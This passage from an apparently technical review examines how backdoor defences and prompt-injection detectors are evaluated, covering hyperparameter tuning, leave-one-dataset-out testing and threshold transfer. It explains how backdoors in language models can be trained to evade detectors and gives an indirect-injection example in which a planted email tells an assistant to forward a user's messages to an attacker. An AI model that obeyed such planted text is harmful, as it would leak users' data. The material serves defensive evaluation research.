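Here $V_M$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models, $V_{MT}$ is the variance due to models doing better on some tasks than others, and $V_{MS}$ is the variance due to models working better with some scaffolds. $V_R$ is the remaining variance, and $n_T$ and $n_S$ are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by $n_T$. On one web-browsing benchmark, even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

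Similarly, adding datasets reduces the uncertainty that comes from testing a defence on only three, but adding attacks or poisoning rates does not.

A mixed-effects model cannot make up for having too few datasets. Hardy and colleagues had only two scaffolds, or kinds of software, for the web-browsing benchmark. On a scale from 0 to 1, they estimated how well the two would agree in ranking models as 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. With three datasets, the variance between them would be similarly hard to estimate, so it may be better to treat the datasets as fixed and report a separate effect for each.

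Simple statistical models assume that effects are normally distributed, which suits attack success rates near 50% better than rates close to 0 or 100%. Hardy and colleagues avoid part of this problem by modelling the log-odds of success, which have no upper or lower limit. Collapsed models would still need separate treatment.

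## Does high variability mean that a defence cannot generalise?

High variability does not mean that a defence cannot generalise. A defence can get a high mean absolute difference score because the method fails on some datasets, or because its default settings don't suit them. The table gives invented attack success rates, in per cent, for two defences that look identical at their default settings.

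| Invented defence | Settings | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Defaults | 5 | 40 | 90 | 30.0 |
| A | Best for each dataset | 5 | 8 | 10 | 1.8 |
| B | Defaults | 5 | 40 | 90 | 30.0 |
| B | Best for each dataset | 5 | 38 | 85 | 28.2 |

"Best" here means the lowest attack success that still leaves acceptable clean accuracy. Without the accuracy condition, a search would favour settings that make the model too inaccurate to use. Defence A works on all three datasets with the right settings, while defence B does badly on datasets 2 and 3 at any setting.

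A real user of defence A may end up somewhere between its two rows. On any one dataset, the attack success rate at the defaults splits into three parts:

$$a_{\text{default}} = a_{\text{best}} + (a_{\text{rule}} - a_{\text{best}}) + (a_{\text{default}} - a_{\text{rule}})$$

Here $a_{\text{rule}}$ is the rate at the settings a defender would choose without knowing the attack. The first part is the limit of the method, the first bracket is the increase from not knowing the attack, and the second bracket is the increase from keeping the defaults. If a sensible rule brought defence A's rate down to 50% on dataset 3, its 90% would split into 10 + 40 + 40, but a test at the defaults gives only the total.

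### The case for default settings

Abad and colleagues call the default settings "the only fair (and realistic)" option, but admit that using them probably made them underestimate several defences. The defaults are fair because no defence benefits from a researcher who happens to know it well, and realistic because users usually have no published strategy for choosing other settings. They also save computing time, since trying 20 combinations of settings for every run would have increased the study's total from 170 days to more than nine years.

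"Only" is too strong, though, because the guidelines in the same paper's appendix also allow tuning, as long as every defence gets the same effort. Defaults aren't neutral either, because researchers tend to find them on the datasets in their own experiments. For most backdoor defences those datasets include CIFAR-10, so a method developed on large photographs would start with an advantage on ImageNet-1K.

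Some settings also describe the attack, so no default can be right for every attack. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) lists the extra settings that eight defences require. Incompatibility clustering, for example, needs an estimate of the poisoning rate. Abad and colleagues varied that rate from 0.5% to 20%, so a fixed estimate would have been wrong in most of their experiments.

### Why retuning is difficult

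A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure attack success, and so cannot use it to tune a defence. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) describes tuning on models known to contain backdoors as arguably a "supervised defense". Some competitions allow this by giving entrants models poisoned with the same attacks as the final test, or similar ones. They also supply models known to be clean, but a real defender who had a clean model could use it instead.

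Knowledge of the attack can also influence settings that look fixed. ANP is a defence that removes neurons whose behaviour is very sensitive to changes in their weights. BackdoorBench lets users choose ANP's threshold by searching on the test data or by setting a constant. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, which introduced the D3 method, uses a constant for a fairer comparison. However, it uses 0.4 instead of the suggested 0.2 because 0.4 gave better results, so the choice of constant still depended on seeing those results.

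Tuning on clean accuracy instead can weaken a defence, because higher clean accuracy often comes with less protection. Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, fine-tune a model with a penalty on moving images towards the attacker's class. A small penalty preserved clean accuracy but left the backdoor in place, while a large one removed the backdoor but reduced clean accuracy. A defender who tuned only for clean accuracy would therefore choose almost no penalty and leave the backdoor in place.

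A better rule is to use the strongest setting that lowers clean accuracy by no more than, say, five points. This works if stronger settings reliably remove more of the backdoor, but the defender cannot check that they do. Another reason for caution is that, in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments on ordinary training, the settings that mattered for accuracy were different from those that mattered for resistance to backdoors.

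The defender may not know whether there is an attack. *Trap and Replace* (2022) argues that such a defender should use the same settings on clean and poisoned data. This is demanding. For instance, if the data contain no poison, all the examples that Anti-Backdoor Learning sets aside are clean, and unlearning them can harm the model.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose tuning against a stand-in attack to get round the problem. They plant their own backdoor with a large trigger, covering 5% to 10% of each input, and find the poisoning rate at which the model suddenly starts to learn it. They then search for training settings that raise this rate without losing much accuracy. Realistic triggers are smaller and harder to learn, so they should need even more poisoned data. The resulting settings made models three to five times more resistant to several real attacks, with a slight loss of accuracy.

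However, they applied this to ordinary training settings, not the settings of a dedicated defence. The argument would be weaker for a dedicated defence, because a backdoor that is easy to learn may also be easy to remove. Settings just strong enough to remove the stand-in could leave a subtler backdoor in place.

### Which claim does each tuning protocol test?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard an algorithm as incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because every such rule relies on an assumption about unseen data. They compared three rules for algorithms that are trained on several kinds of data, such as photographs and sketches, and then tested on a new kind. The first rule picks the settings that do best on held-out examples of the training kinds, which relies on the new data being similar. The second leaves out each training kind in turn and picks the settings with the best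 average result on the omitted kind, which relies on the old and new kinds coming from a common population. The third, which they call an "oracle", uses examples of the new kind to pick the settings.

The choice of rule can create an advantage that a user would never see. The table gives accuracy on a version of MNIST with coloured digits, where the relation between image and label changes between groups of images. Invariant risk minimisation is a specialised method for finding features whose best classifier is the same in every group.

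| Rule for choosing settings | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out examples of the training kinds | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leaving out each training kind in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The specialised method appears nearly 12 points better with the oracle, but at most two points better without it. Choosing settings was still an open problem in this field three years later, when *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023) proposed a new selection rule but acknowledged that it had no automatic way to tune hyperparameters.

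Researchers who test backdoor defences have similar options, and each supports a different claim.

| Protocol | What guides the choice of settings | Claim it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defaults everywhere | Nothing from the new dataset | The published code works unchanged on new data |
| Equal tuning effort | Any measure, as long as every defence gets the same search | One defence beats another after the same amount of work |
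| Tuning on clean data only | Clean accuracy on the new dataset | A defender who does not know the attack can adapt the method |
| Tuning on other datasets | Attack success where the researcher has planted backdoors | Settings found on familiar data carry over to new data |
| Oracle tuning | Attack success on the new dataset | Good settings exist |

Equal effort is hard to define. Twenty trials explore one setting thoroughly but four settings only thinly, so the same budget favours simpler methods. A fixed number of trials also limits how much a researcher may search, but not what information may guide the search. If every defence gets 20 trials guided by attack success, the comparison may be fair to the defences but still be of little use to a real defender.

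Tuning on other datasets avoids this problem, since anyone can plant a backdoor in public data, but the datasets may have little in common. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raise this objection to a proposal to choose settings on an external dataset, and it applies strongly to tuning on handwritten digits and then defending a classifier of photographs. Abad and colleagues advise tuning and validating on several datasets, but this tests transfer only if the validation datasets are separate from the tuning datasets. Otherwise, a good result may only show that the search found a compromise between the datasets it used.

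Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's argument also helps to settle when it is fair to test a defence at its default settings. If the paper gives no other guidance, the test is fair, because using the defaults on every dataset is then part of the published method, as a crude rule for choosing settings. If the paper does explain how to adjust the settings for different datasets, a test that ignores this advice does not evaluate the method as proposed.

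### How much do settings matter?

Some recent defences do come with such advice. D3 moves a model's weights away from their original, backdoored values while trying to keep it accurate on clean images. It does this by minimising

$$-\text{distance} + \lambda\,\max(0,\ \text{classification loss} - \epsilon)$$

where the classification loss measures errors on clean images, $\epsilon$ is the amount of loss the defender will tolerate, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for exceeding it. The paper recommends a $\lambda$ of 1 to 10 for simple datasets such as CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 10 to 100 for complex ones such as ImageNet. A defender can follow this advice without knowing the trigger, although each range is wide and the paper leaves better selection to future work. On Tiny ImageNet with a vision transformer, the researchers changed $\lambda$, $\epsilon$ and the learning rate, and attack success fell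 below 5% for all six attacks. This supports the claim that D3 works there after retuning, not that one configuration works everywhere.

Amula and colleagues have a variant of their defence for users who do not know which class the attacker has chosen. It treats each class in turn as the target, for three passes through the data per class on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100, so a full cycle takes 30 passes on the first dataset and 100 on the second. Running one full cycle on each dataset is a sensible rule. With only 30 passes on CIFAR-100, the defence would never reach 70 of the classes, which would make it look as if it could not handle more classes.

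Their main defence used a single configuration, found by manual search, on every dataset. They tested it against three attacks (BadNets, Blended and Trojan) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. The mean absolute difference score calculated from their results is 6.1. Undefended models score only 1.9, so differences in attack strength matter little here. One configuration can evidently work reasonably well on four datasets, although on Tiny ImageNet attack success was still 14% to 21% and clean accuracy fell by 9 to 16 points.

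I-BAU gets a score of 26.5 in the same comparison, yet it was one of Abad and colleagues' three most consistent defences. On Tiny ImageNet, it left clean accuracy at about 49% and let through 64% to 86% of the attacks. On ImageNet-1K, it ruined the model, which kept attack success low. The same defence can therefore look very consistent or very inconsistent depending on the datasets and how it fails.

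The strongest evidence that settings matter comes from federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the results. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) studied the honest participants' training settings, which are not part of any defence. They reviewed 15 papers on attacks and found that researchers had mostly chosen these settings ad hoc. In the published test of one attack, A3FL, the honest participants' learning rate (the size of each training step) dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame kept the rate constant, the attack's success after it had ended fell by about 42%, and the model's ordinary accuracy fell by up to 9.7%.

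They then searched for one configuration that would work against four attacks, with or without a defence. They recommend that honest participants make ten passes through their data per round instead of the usual two, in smaller batches and with a somewhat higher learning rate. The table compares this configuration with the original settings for two cases. In the results with the new settings, the attacker had also retuned its settings in response.

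| Attack and defence | Attack success: original | Attack success: recommended | Clean accuracy: original | Clean accuracy: recommended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chameleon, no defence | 72.3% | 12.3% | 88.9% | 84.7% |
| A3FL, with the FoolsGold defence | 95.0% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |

In the first case, changing the settings had the effect researchers normally want from a defence. In the second, the attack remained strong, so good settings are not always enough. Lachnit and Karame stress that a defender must choose the settings in advance, while the attacker can adapt to them. They object for the same reason to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's method, which assumes that the attacker trains with the same settings as everyone else.

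Lachnit and Karame's own search does not fully avoid the problem of unknown attacks, because they chose the recommended configuration by measuring attack success and then reported results for the same four attacks. A new attack might do better against it. The evidence on datasets is also limited. The search used CIFAR-10, and although a higher learning rate also helped on Tiny ImageNet, they expect the best values to vary between deployments. Their results clearly show that settings can change the outcome, but provide much weaker evidence that one set of values will suit every dataset.

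### Does low variability show that a defence generalises?

A defence can perform equally well on every dataset in a study and still fail when the attacker trains the model differently. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* with three detectors that judge whether a language model contains a backdoor. PICCOLO and DBS search for text that makes the model give a particular answer. Meta Classifier learns from 100 example models to recognise backdoors using statistics of a model's weights. On a standard benchmark, the three caught between 69% and 81% of the backdoored models.

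Yan and colleagues planted backdoors in a small language model trained to classify either the sentiment of a text or hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained each backdoor with one of three intensities:

| Intensity | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | When training stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When attack success reached 70% |
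| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When attack success reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

Conservative and aggressive training each made detection harder than moderate training in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. On the hate-speech data, changing the training intensity reduced Meta Classifier's detection rate from 100% to 0%.

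Conservative and aggressive training defeat a search for the trigger in different ways. Conservative training makes the model respond only weakly to the true trigger, so the search can find it without flagging it as suspicious. Aggressive training makes the model respond to the exact trigger but not to anything similar, so nothing guides the search towards it.

The experiment covers one model and two datasets, and its main comparison measures only the share of backdoored models that a detector catches, so a detector that flagged every model would score 100%. Even so, a drop from 100% to 0% is hard to dismiss. Abad and colleagues included several poisoning rates in their score, but not different learning rates or training lengths.

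Earlier work had found the same weakness in image models. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, on the theory that the backdoor uses them. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) reports that fine-pruning stopped a backdoor triggered by sunglasses but failed against the same backdoor in a model trained with different hyperparameters. In the second model, clean images activated the backdoor's neurons too.

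The defender's changes can have a similar effect. Companies often quantise a model before using it, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested what this does to Neural Cleanse. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the model choose that class, and it raises an alarm if one class needs an unusually small change. The last column counts a detection as 100 and a miss as 0.

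| Precision of the weights | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Average distance from the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 bits (original) | Detected | Detected | 0 |
| 8 bits | Missed | Missed | 0 |
| 4 bits (simulated) | Missed | Detected | 50 |

Neural Cleanse is perfectly consistent at both 32 and 8 bits, since it finds the backdoor on both datasets at 32 bits and on neither at 8. At 4 bits its variation is the highest possible, because it finds the backdoor on GTSRB but misses it on CIFAR-10. That miss does not show that the method cannot handle CIFAR-10, since it found the backdoor there at 32 bits. Quantising to 4 bits badly damaged the CIFAR-10 model, whose clean accuracy fell from 90.8% to 52.7%, while the GTSRB model lost less than half a point. Both backdoors survived, with success rates of 91.0% and 99.3%.

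The 8-bit result may simply mean that the search was not running properly. At full precision on CIFAR-10, the attacker's class needed a change of size 215.6, against a median of 282.1, but at 8 bits every class needed exactly 27.9. Pandey and Ye suggest that quantisation distorts the search. The search also needs gradients, which common software cannot calculate through layers quantised in this way. Pandey and Ye advise running the defence before quantising the model, which avoids the problem.

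Pandey and Ye also tested four other detectors, all of which missed the backdoor on both datasets at every precision, so their results were completely consistent. Pandey and Ye suspect that the detectors' standard hyperparameters were to blame, but the protocol may also explain the failures. As written, it gives each detector only clean data, and three of the four work by finding poisoned examples or triggered inputs, so those three may have had nothing to find. The experiment used one type of attack and one architecture, which makes it a useful counterexample but weak evidence of how often quantisation causes such failures.

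### What a high or a low score allows a reader to infer

After accounting for chance and differences in the attack, a high variability score shows that results at these settings do not carry over reliably between the tested datasets. This matters to an engineer who plans to run the defence unchanged. Before concluding that the method itself cannot generalise, a researcher would have to search for better settings on the datasets where it failed. Oracle tuning, which chooses settings using the measured attack success rate, is useful for this search, although it is a poor way to demonstrate success. If a wide search finds no acceptable settings even with that information, a defender who lacks it is unlikely to do better.

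A low variability score alone shows only that attack success was similar across the tested datasets. If attack success was also low and clean accuracy high, the reader can infer that one configuration worked against the tested attacks on all of those datasets. This helps people with similar data, who can use the defence without tuning it. It is not evidence of how the defence would perform if an attacker trained the backdoor differently or if the model were quantised before the defence was run.

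## How is consistency tested for detectors that learn from data?

Researchers use leave-one-dataset-out testing, in which they test a detector on a dataset that was not used to train it. Detectors of malicious prompts usually do much worse in this test than on new examples from the datasets used in training. Even a detector that ranks unfamiliar texts well can fail if its alarm threshold was set using a different kind of data.

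### Why a prompt-injection detector needs a different test

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so it can follow part of the material as if it were an instruction. A prompt injection exploits this. For example, if an assistant can read a user's inbox and send email, an attacker could email the user a line telling the assistant to forward earlier messages to the attacker. The assistant might then do so while summarising the inbox. This is an indirect injection because the instruction is in material the model reads, not in the user's prompt.

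A detector scores each text before it reaches the language model, and the application blocks the text if its score is above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of malicious texts that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Users run a backdoor defence from scratch on each dataset, but developers train a detector once, and users then run it on texts the developers never saw. The detector keeps both its threshold and what it learned from its training data, and either can work poorly on the new texts. Changing the threshold can't fix a detector that scores attacks lower than harmless texts.

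### Leave-one-dataset-out testing with four language models

In leave-one-dataset-out testing, researchers train a new detector on all the datasets except one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. They first have to merge datasets that are variants of each other, because otherwise the training data would include data much like the test set.

Fomin used 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets. Two of the datasets, Mosscap and Gandalf, consist of attempts to make a model reveal the same password, so Fomin merged them. Fomin then trained each detector on 16 of the resulting 17 datasets and tested it on the other.

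The detectors used a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, rather than the text itself. For Llama-3.1-8B, the main detector took 4,096 numbers from the model's last layer at the end of the user's message and combined them in a weighted sum (logistic regression). Training this kind of detector takes minutes, so it is practical to train the 17 that the test requires.

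Fomin compared the results with those of the ordinary test, which uses new prompts from familiar datasets, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold, so the AUC does not depend on any particular one. The AUC equals the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

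| Language model | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four models score almost the same on the ordinary test, but the gap between each model's scores on the two tests ranges from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. For Gemma and the two Qwen models, Fomin chose which layer to read by its accuracy on the left-out datasets. This is a mild form of oracle tuning, so the gaps may be slightly larger for a user without those results.

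However, the left-out AUC pools scores from 17 separately trained detectors, and a score of 0.3 may mean something different for each. Pooling scores on different scales can lower the AUC even if every detector ranks the examples in its own dataset well.

### Results on single datasets

The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the main Llama-3.1-8B detector at a threshold of 0.5. Only the six datasets with an official test set have a figure for the ordinary test.

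| Dataset | Contents | Malicious | Ordinary test | Left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIPIA | Instructions hidden in emails, tables and code | 95 | none | 63.1 |
| deepset | Instruction overrides and political bias | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| safeguard | Manipulated context | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 |
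| wildjailbreak | Role-play jailbreaks | 91 | none | 78.6 |
| advbench | Direct harmful requests | 100 | none | 90.8 |
| harmbench | Harmful requests, some with context | 100 | none | 42.8 |
| injecagent | Instructions hidden in tool outputs | 100 | none | 98.9 |
| llmail | Instructions hidden in emails | 100 | none | 71.4 |
| mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 100 | none | 55.8 |
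| 10k_prompts | Varied prompts | 0 | none | 92.4 |
| dolly_15k | Instructions | 0 | none | 99.6 |
| enron | Business emails | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| openorca | Instructions | 0 | none | 98.0 |
| softAge | Prompt-engineering examples | 0 | none | 95.1 |

The gap between the two tests ranges from 1.2 points on safeguard to 25.4 on jayavibhav. The gap of 2.5 points on deepset could easily be due to chance, because its official test set has only 116 prompts and the standard error is nearly 4 points.

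Left-out accuracy averaged 80.6% over the 17 datasets, with a mean absolute deviation of 12.9 points. Fomin also trained a small neural network on the same activations. It averaged 79.7%, but its results varied more, with a mean absolute deviation of 15.3 points.

A good result on one dataset may also depend on which language model's activations the detector uses. The detector caught 98.9% of injecagent's attacks using Llama-3.1-8B's activations and none using Qwen-3.5-2B's.

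### What the averages hide

Easy harmless datasets make the average gap look smaller. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the gap can be at most 0.4 points on dolly_15k and 2.0 on openorca, and these two datasets supply 19% of all the prompts. If a detector loses 20 points on each of two difficult datasets, adding three datasets on which it loses nothing reduces the average loss to 8 points. Pooled AUC has a similar weakness, because almost any attack scores higher than an easy harmless prompt in both tests. Fomin therefore thinks the overall gap of 8.4 points understates the gap on the datasets that matter.

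Accuracy also measures different errors on different datasets. It is the detection rate on an all-malicious dataset and 100% minus the false alarm rate on an all-harmless one. A detector that flagged everything would score 100% on every all-malicious dataset and 0% on every all-harmless one, so its accuracy would be perfectly consistent within each kind. Separating the two kinds gives a clearer picture of the main detector.

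| Kind of dataset | Number | Errors measured | Mean accuracy (%) | Mean absolute deviation (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All malicious | 6 | Missed attacks | 73.2 | 16.5 |
| All harmless | 5 | False alarms | 93.5 | 4.8 |
| Mixed | 6 | Both | 77.2 | 7.4 |

Most of the inconsistency is in missed attacks. The gap between the first two groups depends on the threshold, because a lower threshold would raise accuracy on malicious datasets and reduce it on harmless ones. The detector's false alarm rate on harmless text also varies. It is 0.4% on dolly_15k and 17.4% on enron, more than 40 times as high.

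Restricting the comparison to mixed datasets avoids some of these problems. Fomin reports a gap of 12.5 points for these datasets without BIPIA and 41.1 points with it. The larger figure can't be the main detector's, because BIPIA's own gap would have to be about 91 points to raise the average that far, and an accuracy of 63.1% allows at most 37. Detectors that read earlier layers scored below 8% on BIPIA, so both figures may come from one of them. The main detector's gaps on the four mixed datasets with official test sets average 11.8 points, which also suggests that the reported figures come from a different detector.

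### Do detectors learn to recognise the dataset?

Fomin suggests that the gap arises because detectors partly learn to recognise their training datasets. The datasets are easy to recognise: a classifier that Fomin trained to identify which of 18 sources a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a much larger set of features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each has a recognisable meaning. With the last-layer activations that the main detector uses, the classifier was right 89.1% of the time.

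This shows that the information is available, but a detector does not have to use it, because password-extraction attempts and business emails are easy to tell apart by topic alone.

More direct evidence comes from the weights of a detector trained on the autoencoder's features. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ with all datasets in training and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight with dataset $i$ left out, the feature's retention is

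$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature whose weight is 2.0 with all the data, but drops to 0.5 when one dataset is left out, has a retention of 0.25. Fomin classed features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts and found 14 among the 50 with the largest weights. The count ranges from 7 at a cut-off of 0.3 to 28 at 0.7. Removing the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

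Another experiment removed the 16 activation directions that best identified the dataset. Left-out accuracy fell by 1.75 points overall, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy should have risen if the directions carried only irrelevant information, so some of what identifies a dataset also helps to identify attacks. The effect varied greatly between datasets, with a gain of 21.4 points on llmail and a loss of 34.4 on injecagent.

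Part of the gap may arise simply because the left-out dataset contains a kind of attack missing from the others. Fomin's results from leaving out whole categories support this. Accuracy on the two datasets of harmful requests was 71.1% when one was left out at a time and 44.6% when both were, so training on each had helped the detector with the other. But more data of the same kind does not always help, since accuracy on llmail rose by 9.9 points when the other two datasets of indirect injections were also left out.

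Fomin tried seven published or common remedies. The table gives the change each made to overall left-out accuracy.

| Remedy | Change (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Penalise features that reveal the dataset during training | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight each prompt by one over its dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight each prompt by one over the square root of that size | −0.5 |
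| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Set 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma-3-27B only) | +0.7 |

None of them helped much. The first was also unstable, and Fomin found no settings that both improved accuracy and gave similar results with different random seeds. The search was not exhaustive, so better versions may exist.

### Testing detectors that somebody else has trained

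Someone who downloads a detector cannot retrain it with one dataset left out, and often does not know which datasets its developers used. They can instead test it on several benchmarks and check for overlap with any training data the developers have published. Liu (2026) did this for fifteen detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On*.

Two of the three benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulate AI agents that use tools such as calendars, bank accounts and shop databases. Liu replayed the correct sequence of tool calls for each task without a language model, so every output was guaranteed to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls, and labelled an output as injected if it had changed. The third benchmark, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and code.

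The table gives the detection rates of five of the detectors, with the threshold set separately on each benchmark so that 1% of harmless texts raise an alarm. The differences therefore cannot come from using one benchmark's threshold on another. The last column gives the mean absolute difference score for the three rates. This score would be the same if calculated from the rates of missed attacks.

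| Detector | BIPIA (%) | AgentDojo (%) | τ-bench (%) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 95.1 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 31.9 |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 35.0 |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 23.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 23.7 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |

ProtectAI v2 has the best consistency score of the fifteen detectors because it catches almost nothing on any dataset. The useful detectors' ranking on one benchmark is a poor predictor of their ranking on another. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks.

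False alarms were more predictable. At their default thresholds, the detectors ranked similarly by false alarm rate on AgentDojo and τ-bench, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, including a message confirming a password change. Since one alarm is enough to stop a task, PIGuard would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks.

PIGuard's training data explains its success on BIPIA. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA texts in it, with their surrounding emails, tables or code. None contained the particular attacks used in the test, but they came from the same generator.

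PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Training on an attack's wording evidently did not help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs had none of these attacks in the training sources that Liu searched, but its developers had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool responses. It did best on both agent benchmarks.

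Liu concludes that detectors work on texts whose form resembles their training data. This conclusion fits the results well, but only these two detectors had enough published training data to check, and a search for exact copies misses paraphrases.

### Does one alarm threshold work on every dataset?

A detector can rank texts well on two datasets and still need a different threshold for each. In Fomin's left-out tests, the threshold with the highest F1 ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 on jayavibhav. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged texts that are malicious. Compared with these thresholds, using 0.5 everywhere lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and by less than one on jayavibhav.

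A language model that acts as a judge may have no threshold to adjust, but changing the wording of its instructions has a similar effect. Fomin tried four wordings with Llama-3.1-8B. With the most suspicious wording, the model detected 93% of indirect injections, but it also flagged 40.6% of the harmless prompts in openorca and 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA.

*Gate AI*, a company's evaluation of its own detector, gives more favourable results. Across 12,111 texts, the detector caught 95.4% of attacks with a single threshold, and its false alarm rate was 1.0%. Individual benchmarks still needed different thresholds. The shared threshold flagged too many texts in NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, where the false alarm rate was 2.7%. It flagged too few in BIPIA, where a threshold chosen for that benchmark raised F1 from 80.2% to 91.9% with a false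 alarm rate of 0.0%.

These figures come from cross-validation, so the detector had trained on other texts from every benchmark. They measure whether a threshold carries over between familiar datasets, which is easier than working on a new one. *Gate AI* includes a separate leave-one-dataset-out test, in which F1 was far below average on ilion-bench, a benchmark with an unusual role-playing structure.

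F1 is a poor guide to the choice of threshold. Moving from a threshold of 0.5 to the stricter shared one cut false alarms from 4.2% to 1.0%, while F1 fell only from 98.7% to 97.4%. F1 also depends on the mix of texts. About 73% of the texts in this collection are malicious, so a detector that flagged every text would have an F1 of 84.4%.

Shire and Kim (2026) show in *PIDS-Bench* that choosing the threshold with the highest F1 can give very different thresholds when the same detector is retrained. They trained a detector five times with different random seeds, and the chosen thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904, although F1 on new texts from the same sources varied by no more than 0.002.

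Shire and Kim then tested detectors on 872 harmless prompts about security topics from public collections. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 in the ordinary test flagged about a third of them. Changing the threshold would not have solved the problem, because no threshold on any of their trained detectors kept F1 at 0.95 or more and false alarms on these prompts at 10% or less. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on 600 similar prompts they had prepared themselves, but left many on the public ones. They chose the public prompts to provoke false alarms, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower.

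Thresholds can also fail to transfer to prompts from real users. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors on four language models. They set each threshold to give 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of tidy instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts that people had typed into chatbots. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, raised false alarms on 11.6% to 27.2% of these harmless prompts. Chance error from setting the threshold on only 200 prompts could explain a rate of up to about 9%.

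Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts reduced false alarms but led to more missed attacks. On Llama-2, MTK's false alarm rate fell from 23.6% to 5.4%, and its average detection rate over twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The earlier detection rate was high partly because the original threshold flagged prompts too readily.

The detection rate on Llama-2 was only 11.4% for SAA, a jailbreak that adds a specially chosen ending to a request, despite an AUC of 0.942. Nearly all the SAA prompts scored just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to raise the false alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6% would have caught them all. AUC averages over all false alarm rates, including many that no user would accept, so it does not show whether attacks score just above or just below the threshold in use.

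Detection also depends on the reference prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with ones resembling SAA, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven jailbreaks fell from 78.5% to 72.7%.

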